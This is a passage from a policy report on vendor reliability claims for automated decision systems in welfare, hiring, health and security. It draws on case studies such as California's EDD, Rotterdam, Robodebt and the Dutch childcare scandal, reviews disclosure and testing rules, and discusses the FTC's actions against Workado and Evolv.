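Even then, EDD could have first contacted a small sample. Of 400 people chosen at random from the 1.1 million, it could have expected about 218 to have valid claims. Some would not have replied, but even 100 confirmed claims would have shown that at least a quarter of the sample was legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could also have given workers 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their payments, a safeguard that needed no estimate of accuracy.

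The department was under pressure because criminals were stealing billions of dollars from an emergency federal programme with few safeguards. Nancy Farias, who became director in 2022, told CalMatters that EDD had followed other states' advice and set its fraud filters "on the high end". This meant accepting more wrong flags to catch more fraud, and EDD could have made that choice even with an honest estimate of the error rate.

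The California State Auditor found that EDD also had Bank of America freeze 344,000 debit cards without a plan for releasing the ones that belonged to legitimate claimants. It had earlier found that EDD did not measure whether any of its fraud tools worked. The Legislative Analyst's Office blames a long-standing emphasis on preventing fraud and holding down costs for businesses, whose taxes fund the benefits, and that emphasis would have weakened oversight of any product.

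According to California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, EDD began gathering information to evaluate the software in March 2021, three months after the mass stop. A new state law required the assessment, and the consulting firm Accenture helped with it. The assessment compared the tool's flags with EDD's final decisions on claims. In January 2022, EDD and Thomson Reuters adjusted the alerts to affect fewer legitimate claimants, which suggests that the false alarms had been at least partly avoidable. Some of the information EDD wanted was still proprietary, so the department planned to ask for new contract terms that would give it access.

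According to the published results, the software has all eight features on an industry list and has stopped large sums of fraud, but the results omit the share of flags that were wrong. The savings figures are also hard to reconcile with the outcome of the mass stop. EDD says the tool prevented 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, though it only came into use that December. If 600,000 of the 1.1 million stopped claims were legitimate, at most 500,000 of the 703,378 could have come from that group.

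### What Thomson Reuters told buyers

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes Pondera's proposal to the District of Columbia, in which the company called its software a "force multiplier" for an agency with limited resources and promised to help it pick out the most valuable cases. The claim is about productivity, but a manager could easily take it to mean that a small team would be enough.

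In 2021, well before filing the complaint, EPIC asked the District's human services department for documents on accuracy testing, and the department replied that it had none. EPIC alleges that Thomson Reuters left agencies to rely blindly on its alerts. If the District never received an error rate, it cannot have based its oversight budget on an inflated one, though the sales material may have led it to trust the product.

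Interpreting the alerts took a good deal of judgment. A design document from 2021 lists triggers such as travelling 25 miles or more to a large store, or checking a benefit card's balance at least 12 times in a year. People do both for innocent reasons. Iowa used Pondera's software to pursue overpayments that did not necessarily involve fraud. One man the software flagged regained his eligibility only after a series of appeals.

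EPIC also objects that Thomson Reuters marketed the product for unemployment and food assistance while stating on the same web page that customers could not use it as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits. The disclaimer may protect the company, but it leaves an agency unsure what it may do with a flag. The complaint's claims are allegations, and the FTC would have to investigate to establish whether the marketing was deceptive.

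In April 2021 Thomson Reuters (2021) announced that its product had helped California "identify and prevent up to $60 Billion in fraudulent claims". EDD's later assessment credits the tool with about $10.5 billion for 2020 and 2021 together. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the company took its number from an EDD information sheet and said only that it had "helped". Still, the announcement gave states that read it a very large benefit figure and no error rate. It cannot have misled California, which had stopped the payments four months earlier.

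The same announcement describes the software's output as guidance and leaves agencies to take whatever action they consider necessary. That supports the company's likely defense that it sold flags and EDD decided what to do with them, but it does not excuse the company from telling buyers how many flags to expect to be wrong. Jon Coss, the Thomson Reuters executive in charge of the product, told KQED's *Amid California's Unemployment Crisis, a Tech Gold Rush* that he did not think states could fight the fraud "purely with staffing". He was probably right about the scale of the problem, but the software also created a great deal of new work for staff.

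### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Accenture built the first version in 2017 and handed it to the city in 2018. City staff then developed and ran it until they suspended it in 2021. The model learned from 12,707 past investigations and gave each person a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions.

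Accenture had promoted the approach as a way to treat citizens without bias. This is a reliability claim, but it is harder to test than an error rate because it does not specify which groups the company compared or what difference between them it would have accepted. The known assurances include no figure for how many flagged people would turn out to have broken the rules.

In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's algorithms in *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"). It warned that information such as a person's command of Dutch could stand in for migration background and lead to discrimination. It also found that responsibility for the algorithms was unclear and that the city told residents too little about them. The audit did not establish that anything Accenture said had led officials to neglect the risk of discrimination, although a city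 that accepted an assurance of fairness might well neglect it.

Lighthouse Reports, an outside group of investigative journalists, was able to go further. It obtained the model and its training data and published its findings with WIRED in 2023. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and recalculated the score, which rose if the person was a woman, had children or spoke poor Dutch. They also asked specialists to judge how well the model predicted the outcome of investigations. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, thought it did little better than guessing.

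Human investigators in Rotterdam still had to find a breach of the rules before the city could cut someone's benefits. But they could not undo the burden of being investigated, and the model flagged some groups more often than others. Checking each flagged person carefully also does not show whether the model is flagging the right people. To find that out, the city needed to investigate a random group as well and compare the results.

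Accenture's assurance may have made Rotterdam less careful at the start. It is a weaker explanation for the years after 2018, when the city had the model, the data and staff who could test it. In nearby Nissewaard, by contrast, the vendor was still running the system when outside researchers judged it unreliable.

### A pilot in Amsterdam

Amsterdam, by comparison, developed its own model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Officials hoped it would be fairer than caseworkers and lead to fewer needless investigations. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw documented the project in 2025.

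An early version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and tests on past cases suggested that they had largely fixed the problem. The city still insisted on a pilot with new applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch citizens instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it.

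The promising test results were a kind of reliability claim, and they turned out to be overstated. They did not lead to less oversight, because the pilot was already planned and officials were prepared to stop. Amsterdam had advantages that many buyers lack: its own data scientists, no vendor defending a contract, and the recent example of a national scandal over welfare algorithms. One city's experience cannot show which of these mattered most.

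### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. The scheme spread each person's annual income from tax office records evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have hidden income. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake by averaging quarterly wages.

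Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The number of these checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Robodebt attracted the government because it was forecast to save more than A$1 billion. No vendor had promised the government an accuracy rate. Officials also had reason to know that its averaging method was unsound. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, but it continued the scheme. It also hired the consulting firm PwC to review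 Robodebt but never received a final report.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Better information about the error rate might have helped an honest official argue against the scheme, but the department already had information it did not act on, so a rule against exaggerated marketing would not have changed the outcome.

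### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it chose applications for closer review using a risk model it had developed itself. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher scores to people who were not Dutch citizens.

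The failure happened even though officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. The model did not show them why an application had scored highly. Many parents then lost their entire benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, because the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that any shortfall cancelled the whole benefit. Under that interpretation, even a reviewer who followed the rules perfectly would have ruined innocent families. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

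Political pressure played a large part. Parliament had demanded tougher action after news reports in 2013 about organised benefit fraud, and the tax authority had to show results. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years exposing the injustice. A parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### Comparing the cases

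The next table sets out the evidence on each case. "Review" means human review before the system's output affected someone.

| Case | Reliability claim | Review | Who exposed the errors | Did the claim weaken oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | None in the court's account of the vendors' work | Removed for automatic findings | Claimants and their lawyers | No evidence, and the agency set the rules |
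| California | Promises to detect fraud, with no known error rate | None before payments stopped | Claimants who proved their identity | Possible, but other causes have better evidence |
| Rotterdam | Assurance of unbiased results | Investigators checked flagged people | City auditors and journalists | Possible at first, less likely after 2018 |
| Amsterdam | The city's own promising tests | Pilot before full use | The city | No |
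| Robodebt | No vendor claim | Largely removed | Recipients, tribunal and courts | No |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No vendor claim | Officials reviewed flags without reasons | Parents, journalists and politicians | No |

California and Rotterdam are the only cases here in which the vendor's claims could plausibly have reduced oversight. In both, a company promoted its product and the buyer did too little testing. But these facts are also consistent with the buyer having ignored the promotion. Neither case has a document in which an official cites the vendor's assurance as a reason to check less.

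The Michigan case also suggests that oversight can fail for reasons other than a vendor's claims, though the evidence is weaker than in Robodebt. The agency wanted automatic decisions from the beginning and wrote the rules that produced them. A vendor might still have reassured officials that this was safe, in a bid or a meeting that never came up in court. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal involved no vendor making comparable claims, so oversight can collapse without them, but exaggerated claims could still do harm elsewhere.

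Several buyers kept using their systems after they had good reason to doubt the results. Michigan was losing most appeals, Australia had adverse rulings from its own tribunal, and Indiana expanded its contract with IBM after the pilot ran into trouble. A vendor's inflated claim might explain why an agency starts with too little review, but it doesn't easily explain why the agency does nothing after seeing the errors, unless officials trusted the vendor more than their own records.

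In nearly every case, the people who bore the losses, or outsiders acting for them, found the errors. The agencies had little to gain from looking for them. Michigan's agency could collect penalties, Australia's government expected savings, and EDD faced public anger over fraud. This fits the earlier prediction that a buyer who doesn't bear the losses from an error will neglect it, whatever the vendor says.

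These cases can't show how often overstated claims weaken oversight, because all of them except Amsterdam became known through a public failure. The table would miss an agency that believed an inflated figure, cut its reviewers and never investigated its errors. It would also miss one that distrusted the vendor, tested the system and quietly rejected it. All the cases involve governments, whose records are easier to obtain than those of a bank or an insurer.

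The missing evidence probably exists in ordinary office files. In Michigan, researchers could compare the contractors' bids with the agency's staffing plans to see whether officials decided to remove review before or after hearing about the software's performance. In California, they would need the justification for the emergency contract and the messages in which officials decided to stop payments. KQED reported that the contract began at $771,000 in November 2020 and grew more than fivefold by January. Rotterdam's records from the 2018 handover might show whether the city repeated Accenture's assurance or tested it. A budget memo that gave the vendor's figure and then set the number of reviewers would be stronger evidence than anything now known about these systems.

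## Disclosure rules and duties to test

California's unemployment department evaluated its fraud software only after it had stopped 1.1 million claims and a new state law required an assessment. Other lawmakers and regulators have tried to get AI systems checked sooner, and their rules take three forms. A disclosure rule requires the vendor to state how its system performs. A verification rule requires an independent party to check it. A duty to test requires the buyer to check the system, whatever the vendor has said.

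In the running example, the vendor claims an error rate of 2 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. A disclosure rule that reveals the true rate is enough to make an agency review every case if it bears the full $500 cost of each error. An agency that bears only $100 per error will still review nothing.

Independent verification also changes what the buyer believes, and it makes checking much cheaper. An agency that would have to pay investigators $200,000 to test 400 difficult cases can read someone else's report instead. But the report won't give the agency a reason to care about losses that fall on other people.

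A duty to test changes the buyer's incentive if someone enforces it. Suppose a regulator catches one in 50 agencies that skip an $8,000 audit. An agency with no other reason to do the audit would then do it only if the fine exceeded $400,000. Getting that agency to act on a bad result is harder, because full review would add $1.2 million a year to its own costs. At the same detection rate, the fine for not reviewing would have to exceed $60 million. A duty to test therefore works better if failing the test has a direct consequence, such as having to stop using the system.

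| Rule | What it requires | Who checks performance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor states accuracy | Usually the vendor | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health software certification | Vendor shows test results | The vendor | Ends December 28, 2026 |
| Colorado's AI law | Vendor states known limitations | No required test | Starts January 1, 2027, unless delayed |
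| US federal memoranda | Agency tests high-impact systems | The buyer | In force |
| US bank guidance | Bank validates bought models | The buyer or outside experts | Current, but not enforceable |
| New York City hiring law | Employer gets a bias audit | An independent auditor | In force, weakly enforced |

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct disclosure rule about accuracy. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use for hiring and many that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. A fraud detector would probably count as high-risk if its flags lead an agency to stop payments.

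Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Vendors must register most of these systems in a public database along with their instructions, so a buyer should be able to read the figures before asking for bids.

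The Act sets no minimum accuracy and largely leaves the choice of metric to the vendor. The vendor of the fraud detector in the earlier example could declare 95 percent accuracy without mentioning that 72 percent of its flags are wrong. A regulator might object, because Article 13 also requires information that helps the buyer interpret the output. Until regulators or standards settle the question, a buyer should ask for precision at its own base rate.

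Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor. These duties set a minimum even if an inflated claim convinces the buyer that the system is nearly perfect, but that minimum is vague. Article 26 sets no number of reviewers and does not require the buyer to measure accuracy on its own cases. The buyer has to monitor according to instructions that the vendor writes, and a vendor who wants the product to look cheap to run has little reason to ask for much monitoring.

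Vendors also assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, without an independent check. Exceptions include some biometric systems and medical devices.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Model cards for hospitals

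American hospitals already have a disclosure rule for predictive tools, but it ends on December 28, 2026. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient-records software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but National Law Review reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among these the tool's intended use, the uses it is not meant for, and descriptions of its training and test data. The attributes also cover how well the tool performed in tests. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. However, a vendor could mark some attributes as unavailable, including results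 on data from a different source than the training data. Hospitals especially need those results, because Epic's sepsis model did much worse at the University of Michigan than Epic's documents suggested.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed dropping the cards, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. It finalized the removal in October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools or keep the information current.

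ONC's main evidence was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and govern AI. Both sides may be right. A doctor on a night shift has no time to read a validation study, but a purchasing committee might read it once and use it to set the alert threshold and plan the monitoring. Counting how often doctors open the cards would miss that use. But the commenters' argument doesn't show how many committees read the cards, or whether any tested a tool more thoroughly as a result.

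The hospital surveys can't show whether the disclosure duty changed how much hospitals test. ASTP, as ONC was then known, found that most hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it in 2024, but the duty only took effect at the end of that year. It is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in testing since 2023, although some vendors may have prepared their cards early.

A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract. A large hospital system may get it, while a small hospital has less power to insist.

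### What Colorado vendors must tell buyers

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have imposed much broader duties, but in May 2026 the governor signed a law replacing it before its main requirements took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists the new law's start date as January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, for example in employment, lending, health care and public benefits. The vendor must tell the buyer what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and its known limitations and inappropriate uses. The vendor must also supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and report updates likely to affect performance.

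The list does not include an accuracy figure, so a vendor could disclose that its hiring tool "may be less reliable for applicants with short work histories" without revealing whether it is wrong about 6 percent of them or 40 percent. A manager couldn't work out from that warning how many reviewers to hire. The warning is still useful because it helps reviewers decide where to look, and the experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues suggest that specific warnings help more than general ones.

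Under the law, a human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. But the buyer has to offer this review only when someone asks for it after an adverse decision, and only as far as it is commercially reasonable. People who don't realise that the system made a mistake may never ask for a review.

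The replacement also dropped the duties to carry out impact assessments and maintain a risk-management programme. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may keep doing both, because vendors and buyers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. That would give buyers more reason to look for bias than for errors that affect every group equally.

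This law probably doesn't help the unemployment agency in the running example. It covers decisions about public benefits but not activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) also describes exceptions for organisations subject to the federal health-privacy law and for federally regulated medical devices.

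### Federal agencies that must test

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) went further in April 2025, issuing federal agencies two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. According to GAO, this is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights or safety.

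Under M-25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system before using it and then monitor it for declining performance and harm. The testing must reflect the results the agency expects in practice. The agency must also train the people who operate the system and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't see a vendor's model or data must still test the system. It can send the system queries and examine the answers, or ask the vendor to run test cases and report the results. The first method is safer because a vendor that runs the test could choose which results to report.

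M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, which makes it stronger than a rule that only requires a report. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and limited pilots can be exempt.

M-25-22 directs agencies to secure the contract terms they need for this work. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, contrasts its requirement for independent evaluation with a third memorandum, M-26-04, which OMB issued in December 2025 for large language models. M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate their own models and calls for model cards without setting a minimum level of detail. It also directs agencies to modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". An agency that uses a language model to help decide benefit claims would still have to test it under M-25-21. For lower-stakes uses,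 the agency may have little more than the vendor's own scores on public benchmarks.

It is too early to know whether the memoranda have increased testing. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed described early testing and continuous evaluation as a challenge. But the contracts GAO examined date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued either of the April memoranda, so GAO's findings are better used as a baseline.

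The memoranda also do not bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance.

### Banks and bought models

American banks have been checking the models they buy for much longer. In 2011 regulators issued guidance saying they expected a bank to validate a vendor's model under the same principles as its own, even if the vendor kept parts of it secret. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

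The new guidance still calls validating vendor products "an important element" of managing models. A bank should understand the model's design and the data used to develop it, usually before first use. It should then compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and keep doing so as customers and markets change. For example, a bank that buys a credit model would check whether borrowers with a predicted default rate of 3 percent actually default at about that rate.

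Regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the standing to get something changed. Many of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed lacked either the expertise or the standing.

But the guidance is no longer much of a duty, because a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance mainly targets banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the previous version applied to all banks, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It also excludes generative AI, which writes text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes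 that regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including these two kinds.

Large banks will probably keep validating credit models anyway, because they lose money when borrowers default. They have less reason to look for applicants a model wrongly rejects. The guidance defines model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences", so a bank following it closely could still give little weight to errors that mainly hurt applicants.

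### New York City's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

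If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so employers can't take it as proof that the tool works. A program that selected applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its ratios would be close to 1 in a large enough sample.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools. An employer can also decide that its tool falls outside the law because a person has enough say in the decision, and outsiders can't easily check this. The researchers called the result "null compliance"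 because they could not tell whether a missing audit meant a violation.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcing the rules had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

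Fines can reach $1,500 for each violation after the first, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000. If the employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying, the expected fine is about $5,000, which may be less than an audit costs.

### Are these rules worth their cost?

The complaint that nobody reads disclosures has some support. ONC made it about the model cards, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that voluntary FactSheets often lacked the performance results a reader would need. But participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, who saw an accuracy figure just as they were deciding, did use it when it showed that their AI adviser was poor. A buyer's budget office often doesn't see the vendor's technical documents, so a rule could require anyone requesting money for a system to state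 its tested error rate and the proposed hours of review on the same page.

Disclosure can also favour large vendors, because testing costs about the same however many customers a vendor has. A $1 million test costs $200,000 per customer for a vendor with five customers and $2,000 for one with 500. ONC expects its deregulation to bring more competitors into the market. The market for hospital models was already concentrated in 2024, before the model-card duty began, so the cards did not cause the concentration. That year, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

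Pennic puts the expected savings from the entire rule, which removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven others, at $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. Even if all the savings came from the model cards, they would come to about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals. If each hospital has to spend more than that to get the same information on its own, the rule will have shifted the cost to hospitals and increased it.

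False comfort is a more serious problem because it could cause a rule to reduce oversight. An official who hears that a system is "independently audited" may cut the agency's own checks. That is sensible if the auditor measured the errors the agency cares about, on similar cases and on the version the agency is buying, but dangerous if the auditor only compared selection rates. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to state what they didn't measure, though people may ignore the statement as they ignore other disclaimers.

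A duty to test means buyers don't have to rely on anyone else's figure, but it is hard on small buyers. An agency that decides 100,000 cases a year might check 400 of them to estimate its error rate to within about three points. An agency with 1,000 cases would need to check nearly 300 for the same precision. The small agency might then give up a useful system, or run a test that satisfies the rule on paper but provides very little information. Becker's reports that 86 percent of hospitals in larger systems used predictive models in 2024, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. A strict duty to test could widen that gap.

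Exempting small buyers, as the bank guidance largely does, saves them money but leaves the people they serve less protected.

### Sharing the cost of tests

Small buyers could test AI systems together. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health-care organisations want something similar, namely the federal health department's help in evaluating AI tools. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also recommends more support for hospitals with few resources.

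Suppose 50 agencies plan to buy the same fraud detector, and investigators charge $500 per case to establish the right answer. Each agency would pay $200,000 to test the detector alone on 400 cases. A joint test on 2,000 cases drawn from all 50 agencies would cost each one $20,000 and give a more precise result.

The joint result might not hold everywhere, so each agency would need to put its own estimate of the fraud rate into the precision formula and then check a small local sample in case the system worked unusually badly there. If the joint test found an error rate of 5 percent, an agency that checked 60 of its own cases would expect about three errors, compared with about 12 if the local rate were 20 percent. This check would cost another $30,000, for a total of $50,000 instead of $200,000.

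A central buyer can find problems by monitoring several vendors at once. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has a pilot called WISeR in which six vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They show that in the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

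In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI did not necessarily make errors on those requests, since a cautious system may refer every doubtful case to a person. But the figures show how much work the reviewers were doing, which an official needs to know before cutting their number. The government did not announce the problems itself, so other buyers could learn from its checks only after the lawsuit.

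Shared testing has its own dangers. If all 50 agencies rely on one flawed test, they will all make the same mistake. A vendor that learns the test cases may tune its system to them. A central buyer may also ignore its test results, as Ontario largely did with its test of AI scribes. The province would have served health-care providers better by also publishing each vendor's errors, so that providers could decide for themselves how carefully to check the notes.

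### What nobody has measured

No one has published an estimate of how much any of these rules changes what buyers spend on oversight. The studies of New York's law count audits and notices on websites. Hospital surveys cover whether a hospital evaluated its models, but not how much it spent. ONC estimated the savings for software developers. GAO described agencies' difficulties with testing but did not compare their budgets before and after a rule.

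Researchers could use the end of the model-card duty to gather better evidence. They could ask hospitals how many hours they spend checking models from their records vendor, which the duty covered, and models they built themselves, which it did not, then ask again a year later. If checking of the vendor's models falls relative to the others, the cards probably encouraged it. Checking might instead rise, either because the cards had saved hospitals work by giving them information they now have to find themselves, or because the cards had reassured them too much. Researchers would need to count the errors that reached patients to tell which.

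Researchers could use the bank guidance to make a similar comparison between banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets. Both groups now face less pressure to validate, but regulators still consider the guidance most relevant to the larger banks. In Europe, researchers have about a year to record what buyers spend on overseeing hiring and benefits systems before the AI Act's duties begin in December 2027.

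## Enforcement against false reliability claims

A vendor's advertising can be illegal even if no disclosure rule applies and the contract disclaims every warranty. The main American law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer and could affect the decision to buy. The vendor's intentions don't matter, so an honest mistake about a system's accuracy can still break the law.

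The FTC also requires substantiation, meaning a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises 98 percent accuracy based on a guess breaks this rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The rule is especially useful for products whose errors are hard to find. The FTC might have to establish the right answer in hundreds of cases to prove that a fraud detector's accuracy figure was false, but it can prove that the figure was unsubstantiated just by showing that the vendor's tests don't exist or don't fit the claim.

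Vagueness does not protect a vendor either. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), written for the case against the face recognition company IntelliVision, argues that a seller who leaves a claim ambiguous must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. Ferguson was discussing the word "bias", but the argument could extend to accuracy. If a reasonable manager could take "95 percent accurate" to mean that 95 percent of flags are right, the vendor would need evidence for that too. The vendor of the fraud detector in the earlier example would have none, because only 28 percent of its flags are right.

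Section 5 of the FTC Act covers claims made to schools and companies as well as to individuals. The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the claim, so a statement that misleads a school principal might not mislead an engineer who builds security systems. Buyers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC to act, or on state law and any warranty in their contract.

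### A detector tested on the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that was supposed to tell AI writing from human writing. It advertised an accuracy of 98 percent and told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted, which was mostly marketing copy. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98 percent figure from the students' tests on academic text.

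The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53 percent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, confusing the share of AI texts recognised with overall accuracy. Its complaint also compared the tool to a coin toss, which would correctly identify only half of the human texts. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human texts.

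That would still be too unreliable for a teacher to act on without checking. If 10 percent of a school's essays were AI-written, honest students would have written about two in five of the essays the tool flagged, and the tool would miss nearly half of the AI-written ones.

The FTC warned about wrongly accused students and rejected journalists, but it did not describe any customer who had stopped checking because of the 98 percent figure. Subscribers paid $49 a month for unlimited use, so many were probably individuals or small firms with no review budget to cut.

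An order that became final in August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The proposed version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), lists the records the company must keep if it makes such claims. They include its reasons for thinking the test data suits the expected use, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and any "confusion matrices" (tables of right and wrong answers, like the one for the fraud detector above).

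A buyer would learn a lot from the evidence a vendor keeps to support its claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. But in its summary of the final order, the FTC mentions only a duty to keep the evidence, not to publish it.

Workado also had to email its subscribers to say that the FTC found no proof for the 98 percent figure and that the company had stopped using it. It did not have to notify people who had used only the free version. The email omits both of the students' lower figures, so subscribers could not tell whether the true accuracy was closer to 95 percent or 55 percent. Li and colleagues' participants had a similar problem when they learned that an AI was overconfident but had to guess by how much.

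### Scanners that promised to save staff

Evolv told schools that its weapons scanners would cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors, a claim that bears directly on oversight spending. According to the FTC, it also claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. More than 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners.

In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The following year Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting, but acknowledged that it would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that it might require additional staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand.

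Evolv advertised an outside test of its scanners as "fully independent". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that the company helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report. A school that asked for independent evidence before buying might therefore have received a report shaped in Evolv's favour.

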